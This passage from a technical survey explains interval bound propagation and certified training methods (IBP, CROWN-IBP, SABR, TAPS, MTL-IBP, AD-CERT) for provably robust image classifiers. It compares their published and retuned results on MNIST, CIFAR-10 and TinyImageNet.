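Plain intervals are enough to bound the left-hand side. Because the exponential function is increasing, the bound comes from setting each logit with dⱼ above t to its upper bound and every other logit to its lower bound. This bound can be loose because, as in the worked example of the two-class network, a single input may not produce this combination of logits.

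Qin and colleagues keep more of the connection between logits. They call a specification F(x, z) ≤ 0 "convex-relaxable" if an efficient procedure can find a convex set containing all the values that F takes over the boxes for x and z, together with the x and z that produce them. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and solvers can maximise a linear function over such a set efficiently. Here they replace each exp(zⱼ) with a new variable that lies between the exponential curve and the straight line joining the curve's two endpoints, and they relax every ReLU in a similar way. A solver then maximises the left-hand side over all the logits and hidden neurons together, and a maximum below zero proves that the specification holds. The method still needs propagated bounds to fix the endpoints, but solving the maximisation problem takes far more computation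 than IBP.

Qin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with distances from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They set t to 0.23, which treats different vehicles as similar to each other, and different animals too. At every perturbation radius up to 6/255, at most 0.9% of test images were left undecided, with neither a proof nor a violation found by gradient search. Two classifiers with similar test accuracy differed on this requirement, which was provable for 93.5% of images with one and 84.3% with the other.

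A requirement can involve the network's inputs as well. In another of their experiments, a network predicts the next state of a pendulum that is losing energy to friction. The predicted energy must not exceed the current energy, where

energy = mgh + ½ml²ω²

for a pendulum with mass m, length l, height h and angular velocity ω, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Bounding the two energies separately does not work. Imagine a network that returns the current state unchanged. It meets the requirement exactly, but the highest energy in the box minus the lowest is positive, so the intervals prove nothing. With a convex relaxation of the squares and products, Qin and colleagues proved the requirement for 70.00% of test states at a radius of 0.02. A search over a fine grid of 239,000 points put the true share at 73.98%.

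### Requirements on gradients

Many methods for explaining a network's predictions rely on the gradient of its output with respect to its input, which shows how strongly each feature affects the output. Small changes to an input can alter such an explanation drastically. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) use intervals to limit how much the explanation can change in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*.

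They first run ordinary IBP, which gives bounds on the input of every activation. These determine the possible slopes. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input is always positive, 0 if it is always negative, and otherwise something in [0, 1]. The chain rule then computes the gradient by multiplying weights and slopes from the last layer back to the first, and intervals can follow each multiplication. For two matrices with centres A and B and radii R and S, every possible product differs from AB by at most

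|A| S + R |B| + R S

in each entry. When R is zero this is the usual affine rule. The whole calculation takes about as long as four ordinary runs of the network.

The two-class network worked by hand earlier has margin 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.3, and x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.2] over the box. The slope of the ReLU is therefore in [0, 1], so the derivative of the margin with respect to x₁ is in [0, 2]. Because the derivative is never negative, this proves that raising x₁ cannot reduce the margin anywhere in the box. A lender could express the requirement "a higher income never lowers the credit score" in the same way.

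Wicker and colleagues require the interval for each entry of the gradient to be narrow, and they add the sum of the widths to the training loss. In one test on financial data, an attacker changes an applicant's details slightly to make gender appear among the five most influential features. Only networks trained with the interval penalty had useful guarantees against this, and they lost no accuracy. On MNIST, however, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points for every 0.01 added to the training radius. Some drop in accuracy is to be expected, because the penalty reaches zero only if the gradient is constant in the box, which makes the loss being explained linear in the input there.

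More recent work extends the idea to the motion of a controlled system. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train a controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors whose state has ten variables. They want the system to be contracting, which means that any two trajectories that stay in the region approach each other exponentially fast. This holds if a matrix built from derivatives of the system and the controller satisfies an eigenvalue condition at every state in a box. Harapanahalli and colleagues bound each entry of the matrix with CROWN and then only need to check 2¹⁰ = 1,024 particular matrices. Training took less than ten minutes.

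They also found that the way the condition is written affects whether interval arithmetic can prove it. Their one-dimensional example compares two expressions that are equal for every state and must not be positive. Interval arithmetic bounds one within [−5.75, 1.5], which is inconclusive, and the other within [−5, 0], which proves the condition. The successful version combines terms before multiplying them by a shared factor, so fewer variables appear more than once.

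### Testing a requirement

An engineer can check in a few minutes whether a requirement suits interval bounds:

1. Write a constant lower and upper bound next to every input. If one box is not enough, count how many it takes.
2. Write the postcondition as inequalities that must all hold. If it contains an "or" that cannot move into the precondition, intervals will often fail.
3. Check that each inequality is linear in the outputs, or at least consists of operations with known interval rules. Rewrite it so that each variable appears as few times as possible.
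4. Check that the requirement concerns a single run of the network. Comparing the outputs for two unknown inputs does not fit the form.
5. Pick one situation that the requirement should cover and one that it should not, and test whether the box contains only the first. This catches reversed limits and empty boxes.

For a network that controls a heater, interval bounds can express the requirement "If the room is above 25 °C, the heater runs at no more than 10% of its power", as long as every sensor has a minimum and a maximum. They cannot express the same requirement if its condition is changed to "If the room is warmer than the air outside", because the limit on one temperature then depends on the other.

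## Turning interval bounds into a training loss

Certified training adjusts a network's weights to make the lower bound on the margin positive for as many examples as possible. Gradient descent minimizes a single number, so certified training first turns the bounds into a loss.

### Worst-case logits

Gowal and colleagues start from the box that IBP returns for the logits. For an example with correct class y, they build a vector ẑ of worst-case logits:

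ẑ[y] = lower bound of z[y]

ẑ[k] = upper bound of z[k], for every other class k

They then apply cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, as if ẑ were an ordinary output. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits:

ℓ(z, y) = ln( 1 + Σ exp(z[k] − z[y]) ), summed over all k ≠ y

The loss ℓ(z, y) rises whenever the difference z[k] − z[y] between the scores of a wrong class k and the correct class y increases. No input in the box can make this difference larger than ẑ[k] − ẑ[y], so ℓ(ẑ, y) is at least as large as the loss at any input in the box. Elision gives a tighter bound by replacing each ẑ[k] − ẑ[y] with the negative of the merged lower bound on the margin z[y] − z[k].

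For the two-class network worked by hand earlier, with both inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, the losses are:

| Calculation | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case from separate logit ranges | −0.1 | 0.744 |
| Worst case with elision | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Clean loss at the centre (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.554 |

The last two rows agree because the lowest margin in the box also occurs at its centre. A margin of zero gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, so the first value leaves the property unproved and the second proves it. With more than two classes, a worst-case loss below ln 2 still proves robustness, but a loss above ln 2 no longer rules it out.

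A loose bound also changes what the network learns. Suppose the hidden neuron a₁ enters both logits with weight w (w = 1 in the original network). The true margin is 2a₂ + 0.3 for any w, since a₁ cancels. Bounding the logits separately gives a lower bound of 0.3 − 0.4w, so training on this bound would push w towards zero and disconnect a neuron that does not affect the true margin.

The same pressure acts throughout a network. The radius after an affine layer is |W| r, and its derivative with respect to one weight is the sign of that weight times the radius of the corresponding input. Training to reduce the radius therefore shrinks weights, most strongly those with wide input intervals. This is consistent with the very sparse filters that Gowal and colleagues found in the first layer of their trained networks. It also fits their conclusion that IBP limits a network's capacity, so larger networks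 are often preferable.

To keep the network accurate on unperturbed inputs, they mix in the clean loss:

L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y)

With κ = ½, L in the example is 0.649 with separate ranges and 0.554 with elision. At ε = 0 the two terms are equal, so L is the ordinary training loss.

Requirements that do not compare classes need a different function. If u is the upper bound on cᵀz + d and the requirement is cᵀz + d ≤ 0, training can penalise max(0, u) or its smooth version, softplus, ln(1 + exp(u)). For classifiers, cross-entropy works better. In a test on MNIST at ε = 0.4, Gowal and colleagues replaced softplus with cross-entropy in their smallest network and reduced the verified error by 4.42 percentage points. Verified error is the share of test images without a proof of correct and robust classification, or 100% minus the certified accuracy. Adding elision brought the total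 reduction to 5.15 points.

### The training schedule

Training on this loss at full strength from the first step does not work. Gowal and colleagues therefore introduce it gradually:

1. **Warm-up.** Train on the clean loss alone, with κ = 1 and ε = 0. This takes 2,000 steps on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10.
2. **Raise ε.** Increase it linearly from 0 to a target ε_train, over 10,000 steps on MNIST and 50,000 on CIFAR-10.
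3. **Lower κ.** During those same steps, reduce it linearly from 1 to its final value.
4. **Train at full strength.** Keep both values fixed until the end, which comes after 60,000 steps in total on MNIST and 100,000 on CIFAR-10.

Papers differ on the final value of κ. Gowal and colleagues recommend ½ in their main text, but report in their appendix that they tried both 0 and ½ and kept the better result. Kaulen and colleagues describe the original schedule as running from 1 to 0. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) attach κ to the worst-case term instead, so their κ rises from 0 to ½ or 1. Copying a value of κ therefore requires checking which term it multiplies.

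Zhang and colleagues used plain IBP to train the same CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 with a final κ of either ½ or 0. A final κ of ½ gave a natural error of 49.01% and a verified error of 72.68%. A final κ of 0 reduced the verified error to 70.81% but raised the natural error to 58.43%.

The target ε_train can also be larger than the test radius. Gowal and colleagues found that robustness then carries over better to new images. Their best MNIST network for ε = 0.1 was trained at 0.2, and their best for ε = 0.3 was trained at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, they trained at a radius 10% larger than the test radius.

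### The results of 2018

With this recipe, Gowal and colleagues improved on most of the best verified errors then published:

| Dataset | ε | Natural error | Verified error | Earlier verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.23% | 3.67% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.66% | 8.05% | 19.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50.51% | 67.96% | 78.22% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 84.04% | 93.87% | none |

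The error on ImageNet is high, but no earlier work had proved an error below 99.9% there, which is what a constant answer would get with 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, training for the guarantee clearly raises the natural error, which was 16.66% with ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal and colleagues that the CIFAR-10 network had also been trained with an adversarial loss, computed at points found by PGD. Training without this loss gave a verified error of 72.91%. At the smaller radius of 2/255, IBP had a verified error of 49.98%, compared with 46.11% for a later version of Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation. Both results pointed towards later methods, which use tighter bounds or adversarial examples alongside intervals.

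### How training fails

When Gowal and colleagues left out the gradual increase of ε on MNIST, none of their networks exceeded 11.35% accuracy. A network that answers "1" for every image would get the same accuracy, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images show a one.

Training can collapse because the first bounds are so wide that the worst-case logit differences, and with them the loss, can be in the hundreds or thousands. A network that gives all ten classes the same logit for every input has output intervals of width zero and a loss of only ln 10, or about 2.3. Gradient descent can reach this solution quickly by shrinking weights and switching off neurons. Leaving it is hard, because any weight change that makes the output depend on the image also widens the intervals. A worst-case loss that settles near the logarithm of the number of classes, with accuracy near the share of the most common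 class, is therefore a sign of collapse.

Shi and colleagues also found that training on interval bounds favours inactive neurons. A ReLU is inactive when its input is negative throughout the box. It then outputs exactly zero, so it adds no width to the next layer. If too many neurons are inactive, the network loses capacity, and training cannot easily reactivate them because no gradient passes through them.

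Even a run that avoids collapse can lose accuracy if ε rises too fast. Shi and colleagues trained the same network with plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using two schedules. Raising ε over 80 epochs (passes through the training data) of a 160-epoch run gave a natural error of 53.80% and a verified error of 67.01%. Raising it over 20 epochs of a 70-epoch run gave errors of 58.72% and 69.88%. Researchers usually guarded against this with long schedules, such as the 3,200 epochs used by Gowal and colleagues.

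### Tighter bounds at the start

CROWN-IBP addresses the wide early bounds directly. In training, Zhang and colleagues combine its lower bound on each margin with the one from plain intervals:

m = (1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_CROWN-IBP

β usually falls from 1 to 0 as ε rises, so training starts with the tighter bound and ends with plain intervals. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss computed from m is still an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. The clean term with weight κ can be added as before.

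Ending with intervals makes sense at large radii because tighter relaxations can train worse networks there, for reasons that a later section examines. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout and reached a verified error of 46.03%, compared with 55.19% for their best IBP network. At 8/255, where β fell to 0, CROWN-IBP reached 66.94% and IBP 70.81%. CROWN-IBP was also more stable than plain IBP, which failed to converge on some of the architectures they tried with short schedules and no clean loss.

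### Better starting weights and shorter schedules

Shi and colleagues went after the causes of the instability instead, and kept plain intervals throughout. Their first remedy is a new initialisation. At the start of training, an affine layer with n inputs per neuron multiplies the average interval width by n times the average absolute weight, and the ReLU after it halves the width on average. The overall factor is

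(n/2) · E|W|

where E|W| is the average absolute weight. For normally distributed weights with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, E|W| equals σ√(2/π). Choosing σ = √(2π)/n makes the factor exactly 1, so the intervals keep their average width from layer to layer.

The second remedy is batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each neuron's values using their mean and variance over a batch of examples. Shi and colleagues apply it after every affine layer, computing the mean and variance from unperturbed inputs. This moves the centres of the intervals towards zero, so fewer neurons stay permanently inactive.

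Finally, they add two penalties while ε is rising. One applies when the average interval in a hidden layer becomes much wider than at the start of the network. The other applies when either active or inactive neurons dominate the contributions to a layer's mean and variance. Both penalties fade to zero as ε approaches its target, after which training uses the worst-case loss alone.

Their tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 160 epochs, show how much each part contributed:

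| Setting | Natural error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP without batch normalisation | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| Batch normalisation after every layer | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| The same, with the new initialisation | 54.59% | 67.63% |
| The same, with the initialisation and both penalties | 51.72% | 65.58% |

Batch normalisation and the penalties account for most of the gain. The initialisation made results slightly worse on its own and helped only when combined with the penalties, although Shi and colleagues found it more useful in deeper networks. Their best run reached a verified error of 65.03% in under three hours on one graphics processor, while they estimate that the original schedule of 3,200 epochs takes about 45 processor-hours. In the same short runs, a faster implementation of CROWN-IBP had a verified error of 69.67%, worse than plain IBP, so its earlier advantage depended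 partly on long training.

### Giving up the upper bound

All these methods sacrifice much natural accuracy because they train against a worst case that may not exist. Since 2022, the leading methods have reduced this effect by combining interval bounds with adversarial examples. The resulting loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it is not an upper bound. The same is true of the original mixture whenever κ is above zero, because including the clean loss can make the total lower than the true worst-case loss.

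An unsound training loss does not weaken the final certificate. After training, a verifier checks the network on each test image over its full ε-ball, and a sound verifier's proof is valid however the weights were trained. At worst, fewer proofs succeed. But a low training loss is no longer evidence of robustness, and plain intervals are often too loose to verify the trained network. Methods that use an unsound loss therefore rely on branch and bound, which splits a verification problem into cases, such as a ReLU being active or inactive, and bounds each case separately.

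### SABR: a small box around an attack

The first of these methods, SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), comes from Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*. It propagates only a small part of the ε-ball, chosen to lie where the network is weakest. Its size depends on a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

1. Search the ε-ball with PGD for the input with the highest loss.
2. Move that point inwards, if necessary, until every coordinate is within (1 − λ)ε of the original input.
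3. Put a box of radius λε around it. Step 2 ensures that this box lies inside the ε-ball.
4. Propagate the small box with IBP and compute the worst-case loss as before.

In the two-class network, suppose PGD returns (0.4, 0.6), one of the points with the lowest margin, and λ is 0.2. The point moves to (0.42, 0.58), and the new box has radius 0.02. Over this box, a₁ lies between 0.96 and 1.04, and a₂ is always 0. Without elision, the lower bound on the margin is 0.96 − 0.74 = 0.22, which gives a loss of 0.589. The true worst-case loss is 0.554 and the full box gave 0.744, so the smaller box removes most of the overestimate.

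Here the result is still above the true worst case, but only because PGD found the right region. If PGD misses the worst input, the small box may miss it too. With λ = 1, SABR is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

Shrinking the input box tends to shrink the output box more than proportionally. An affine layer scales the output radius in proportion to the input radius, but a ReLU does not. If a neuron's input is centred at −1, a radius of 0.5 leaves its output at exactly 0, while a radius of 2 gives the interval [0, 1]. Müller and colleagues prove that when inactive neurons outnumber active ones, the average output radius grows faster than linearly with the input radius. They observed roughly exponential growth in trained networks.

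The smaller penalty leaves more ReLUs active. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.9% of ReLUs were active on unperturbed images after SABR training, compared with 26.2% after IBP and 36.5% after adversarial training. Over the whole ε-ball, 3.67% of ReLUs could switch state, which leaves a verifier few cases to split. That share is about three times as high as with IBP but far below the 65.5% for adversarial training.

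Although SABR trains with intervals, plain interval bounds soon fail to certify the full ball as λ shrinks. Certified accuracy under branch and bound first rises because the network becomes more accurate, then falls once the network is too complex to verify.

### TAPS: intervals first, then a search

*TAPS* (2023) divides the network, whereas SABR divides the input region. Melis and colleagues describe TAPS as using IBP for the earlier layers and adversarial training for the later ones. IBP bounds the hidden values with a box, and PGD searches that box for the values that cause the highest loss in the remaining layers. The box is too large, which raises the loss estimate, but the search may miss the maximum, which lowers it. These errors partly cancel, and the result can be above or below the true worst-case loss.

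The search returns a single point, and ordinary differentiation does not determine how that point should move when the box changes. TAPS therefore defines its own rule, the gradient connector, for passing gradients from the point back to the bounds, which lets both parts of the network train together. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the full ε-ball.

### MTL-IBP and other weighted averages

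De Palma and colleagues suspected that the details of such combinations matter less than being able to adjust them. They call a family of losses "expressive" if one parameter α moves it continuously upwards from the adversarial loss at α = 0 to the certified loss at α = 1. SABR meets this definition with α = λ. To test the idea, they built three much simpler examples. Write L_adv for the loss at the attack point and L_IBP for the worst-case loss from intervals:

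MTL-IBP: L = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP

Exp-IBP: L = L_adv^(1 − α) · L_IBP^α

CC-IBP: L = cross-entropy of the averaged margins, (1 − α) · m_adv + α · m_IBP

MTL stands for multi-task learning, because the formula treats resistance to attacks and provability as two tasks. CC stands for convex combination, a weighted average with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses. Each method keeps α constant during training, while ε still rises gradually from 0.

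The formulas differ most when the interval loss is very large. In a two-class problem with L_adv = 0.5, L_IBP = 50 and α = 0.01, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.995, CC-IBP 0.730 and Exp-IBP 0.524. De Palma and colleagues prove that, with cross-entropy, MTL-IBP is never below either of the other two. Exp-IBP therefore needs a larger α for a similar effect. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the α that best balanced natural and certified accuracy was about 0.1 for Exp-IBP, about 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP. At 8/255 it was around 0.5 for all three.

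With such small weights, the training loss gives almost no guarantee about the worst-case loss. Since L_adv cannot be negative, the true worst-case loss is at most the MTL-IBP loss divided by α. At α = 0.01, that bound is 100 times the training loss, which is usually too high to prove anything.

All three methods matched or exceeded the best earlier results for ordinary ReLU networks. On the 64 × 64 version of ImageNet at 1/255, Exp-IBP reached 22.73% natural accuracy, and its certified accuracy of 13.30% was more than twice the 6.13% that Gowal and colleagues had reported. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR as carefully on the larger datasets, it performed about as well as the new losses, which supports their view that adjustability matters more than the particular formula. However, they followed common practice and tuned on the evaluation data, so the absolute figures are probably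 somewhat optimistic.

They also tested a common explanation for why these methods succeed, that the new losses estimate the true worst case more accurately. They trained networks with various values of α and used branch and bound to get a much tighter upper bound on each network's worst-case loss. The networks whose training loss was closest to this tighter bound did not perform best. The best networks had a training loss above the bound at a radius of 2/255 and below it at 8/255. The weight α is better understood as a setting to tune for a given radius and verifier than as a correction for the error in the interval bounds.

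### Adversarial distillation

In 2026, Melis and colleagues replaced the adversarial part of MTL-IBP with a lesson from a second network. Knowledge distillation trains a "student" network to reproduce the class probabilities of a "teacher", which carry more information than the correct label alone. In their method, AD-CERT, the teacher has the same architecture as the student and has already gone through adversarial training. Its weights no longer change. The loss is

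L = (1 − α) · KL( P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x′) ) + α · L_IBP

where x′ is an attack point that PGD finds against the student. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The student thus learns to give the same answer on the attacked image as the teacher gives on the original. The interval term doesn't involve the teacher at all.

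Distillation sets a finite target for the margin between logits, whereas ordinary cross-entropy with a fixed label keeps falling as the margin grows. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.09, the distillation term is lowest when their logits differ by ln 10, or about 2.3. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with interval bounds, although they do not test that explanation separately.

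They tested whether attacked inputs were needed by training students on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 without the interval term. The teacher classified 72.41% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. A student trained to match the teacher only on clean images scored 30.72%, while one trained to match it on attacked images scored 73.62%.

The interval term makes the student's robustness provable but lowers its accuracy. At 2/255, the teacher had a natural accuracy of 88.67%, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The student had a natural accuracy of 79.21% and a certified accuracy of 65.08%. At 8/255, natural accuracy dropped by more, from 73.55% to 53.69%.

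An earlier distillation method, CC-DIST, also uses interval bounds but matches the values of a hidden layer instead of the output probabilities. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT certifies up to 5.40 percentage points more images than CC-DIST in a shared setup. That gap comes from their own run of CC-DIST, which certified 59.80% at 2/255, below its published 64.60%. Compared with the published figures, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.3 to 0.5 points higher on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, but its natural accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points lower.

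The published CIFAR-10 results for the main methods, as natural accuracy followed by certified accuracy, are:

| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP with the remedies of Shi and colleagues | 66.84% / 52.85% | 48.94% / 34.97% |
| SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 52.38% / 35.13% |
| STAPS | 79.76% / 62.98% | 52.82% / 34.65% |
| CC-IBP | 80.09% / 63.78% | 53.71% / 35.27% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 53.35% / 35.44% |
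| Exp-IBP | 80.61% / 61.65% | 53.97% / 35.04% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |

At the small radius, adding adversarial examples to IBP raised certified accuracy by about ten points. At the large radius, eight years after the original method, the highest and lowest certified accuracies differ by little more than one point. Each group tuned its methods differently, and Kaulen and colleagues found that recent progress looks even smaller when every method receives the same tuning.

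## Certifying the trained network and comparing methods

Branch and bound can take many minutes per image, which is too slow to run on every image in a test set. Researchers therefore usually try faster methods first when certifying a trained network.

### From cheap bounds to branch and bound

For each test image:

1. Classify the unperturbed image. If the answer is wrong, the image counts towards neither natural nor certified accuracy.
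2. Search the ε-ball with PGD. If the search finds a misclassified point, the image is not robust.
3. Bound the margins with plain IBP. If every lower bound is positive, the image counts as certified.
4. Otherwise, try CROWN-IBP and then CROWN.
5. Give the images that remain to a branch-and-bound verifier with a time limit.
6. Count every image that is still undecided as not certified.

Kaulen and colleagues run the bounding methods in this order, so each one handles only the images that the methods needing less computation failed to certify. All of the methods are sound, so a success by any one of them certifies the image.

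When branch and bound splits on the state of a ReLU, the bounds tend to tighten in both cases. If a case remains undecided, the verifier splits it again. The verifier certifies the image once it has proved every case, and stops early if it finds a counterexample in any of them.

How much branch and bound adds to certified accuracy depends on the network. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues reported 51.35% without it and 63.24% with it. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%.

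Branch and bound also leaves some images undecided. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give figures for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. One of them classifies 83.54% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At a radius of 2/255 and with 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of the images and left 6.58% undecided, so the true share of robust images lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version of the network, the verifier certified 60.28% and left 14.33% undecided, which puts the true share between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network may therefore be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy, because certified accuracy depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as on the network.

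### What accuracy under attack can tell

A PGD search lowers the measured accuracy only when it finds a real counterexample. The images that survive it include every robust image, and perhaps some whose counterexamples the search missed. This gives a fixed order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ natural accuracy

Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on certified accuracy. A stronger attack can lower this limit, but no attack can certify the images that survive it.

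Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can rank networks in opposite orders. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compared adversarial training with IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.1. The adversarially trained network withstood attack on 98.97% of test images and the IBP network on 98.27%. The verifier certified 98.26% of images for the IBP network, almost the maximum possible given the attack result. For the adversarially trained network, *CTBENCH* put certified accuracy at about zero, because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A sample of ten could be consistent with a true share of up to about a quarter, which would still be far below 98%.

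### Giving every method the same code and tuning

Published results are hard to compare because groups use different schedules and verifiers and put different amounts of effort into tuning. Mao and colleagues built CTBench to remove these differences. They implemented eight training methods, two of them purely adversarial, in one library and used each to train CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network that most recent work on certified training uses.

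Mao and colleagues also corrected errors in existing code. Some programs processed each batch in parts to save memory and computed the batch normalisation statistics from each part instead of the whole batch. Others used different statistics for the clean loss and the robust loss in the same training step. Mao and colleagues also searched for a stronger penalty on the size of the weights, because many published settings led to overfitting.

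Almost every method improved, and the older ones often gained most. These are the certified accuracies for IBP and MTL-IBP:

| Benchmark | IBP, published | MTL-IBP, published | IBP, CTBench | MTL-IBP, CTBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.62% | 93.80% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 63.24% | 55.99% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.44% | 35.28% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 26.09% | 19.82% | 27.73% |

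MTL-IBP's lead shrinks from about half a point to about a tenth of a point at the two large radii, but remains about eight points at the small radii.

CTBench still reports one configuration per method, and the tuning often favoured certified accuracy. For SABR at 2/255, certified accuracy rose from the published 62.84% to 63.61%, but natural accuracy fell from 79.24% to 77.86%. Neither result is better on both measures, so comparing single configurations can't show which way of training is better.

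### Searching the whole trade-off

Kaulen and colleagues compare sets of configurations instead. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both natural and certified accuracy and better on at least one. The configurations that no other dominates form the Pareto front, where improving one accuracy means giving up some of the other.

The search for the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next settings to try. Each search ran for 100 trials with each of three random seeds, giving 300 trials per benchmark. The search covered the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius, the attack settings and the parameters specific to each method. It excluded extremes. At 2/255, for example, a configuration needed at least 60% natural and 40% certified accuracy.

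Running branch and bound on every trial would have taken far too long, so the search used only the certified accuracy from IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues then used α,β-CROWN to check the configurations on each front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Where a front had more than five configurations, they grouped near-duplicates and checked one from each group.

For comparison with earlier papers, they list two configurations per method from the resulting fronts. Each entry below gives natural accuracy followed by certified accuracy, all with CNN7:

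| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, higher natural | 71.40% / 55.54% | 52.59% / 35.09% | 34.24% / 20.79% |
| IBP, higher certified | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP, higher natural | 76.78% / 59.86% | 55.11% / 33.77% | 32.38% / 20.71% |
| CROWN-IBP, higher certified | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
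| SABR, higher natural | 81.96% / 64.11% | 56.06% / 34.26% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| SABR, higher certified | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP, higher natural | 79.95% / 63.99% | 55.29% / 34.49% | 39.80% / 30.45% |
| MTL-IBP, higher certified | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

At the small radii, SABR leads where natural accuracy is high, and MTL-IBP leads where certified accuracy is high. MTL-IBP's lead is clear on TinyImageNet, at nearly two points, but is only 0.10 points on CIFAR-10. Retraining with three seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, and Kaulen and colleagues treat differences from earlier results as insignificant if they are smaller than that. SABR's lead on CIFAR-10 is more convincing, because its natural accuracy is about two points higher at nearly equal certified accuracy.

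At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. Kaulen and colleagues find IBP and CROWN-IBP strongest at high natural accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP strongest at high certified accuracy. Among the listed configurations, however, SABR has the highest natural accuracy and IBP the highest certified accuracy. The order probably matters little, because the certified accuracies range only from 33.77% to 35.35%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. They found the same on MNIST at 0.3, where IBP reached 94.00% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 93.73%.

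Much of the apparent progress came from poor tuning of the older methods. CROWN-IBP originally reached 71.52% natural and 53.97% certified accuracy at 2/255, more than five points below the new result on both measures. Later papers had dropped the gradual move from the clean loss to the worst-case loss, which turned out to matter for both IBP and CROWN-IBP.

Kaulen and colleagues, like De Palma and colleagues, chose their settings on the test images. To measure how much this inflates the results, they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a random fifth of the training images held out for validation. Every method's new front was worse than its old one at 2/255, and this was almost always true at 8/255 as well. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop, but the figures in the table and in most earlier papers are probably too high.

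### Choosing a method

The choice of training method should depend on the perturbation radius. At a large radius, plain IBP is a sensible starting point because it needs no attack during training and the networks it produces are easy to verify. In CTBench at 8/255, IBP's certified accuracy was 0.20 points below its accuracy under attack, so a better verifier could raise it by at most that much.

At a small radius, the combined methods are worth their extra computation. At 2/255, MTL-IBP has more than eight points higher certified accuracy than IBP and about ten points higher natural accuracy. SABR suits applications that need high natural accuracy, while MTL-IBP suits those that need as many proofs as possible. On CIFAR-10, their results are close enough that a team with working code for one has little reason to switch.

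Choosing good settings affects results more than small differences between methods do. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the weight κ of the clean loss had a large effect, and IBP did better with more training on the clean loss than earlier papers had used. The main setting is the size of the small box for SABR and the weight α for MTL-IBP. Training at a radius larger than the test radius also shifts the balance between clean and certified accuracy, often towards certified accuracy.

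A full search may not be necessary if good settings already exist. Kaulen and colleagues took the published MTL-IBP settings and varied only α, over 20 values. At 8/255 this gave a front about as good as the full search did, but at 2/255 the full search did somewhat better.

The next step is to set the lowest acceptable natural accuracy and look for the configuration with the highest certified accuracy among those that meet it. Bounds that are quick to compute can narrow down the candidates on validation images. At 8/255, these bounds ranked configurations almost exactly as branch and bound did. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation was only 0.33, so it is safer to keep several candidates for the final check in that setting. Training each candidate with several seeds shows whether its lead was due to chance. The test images should not be used until the choice is final.

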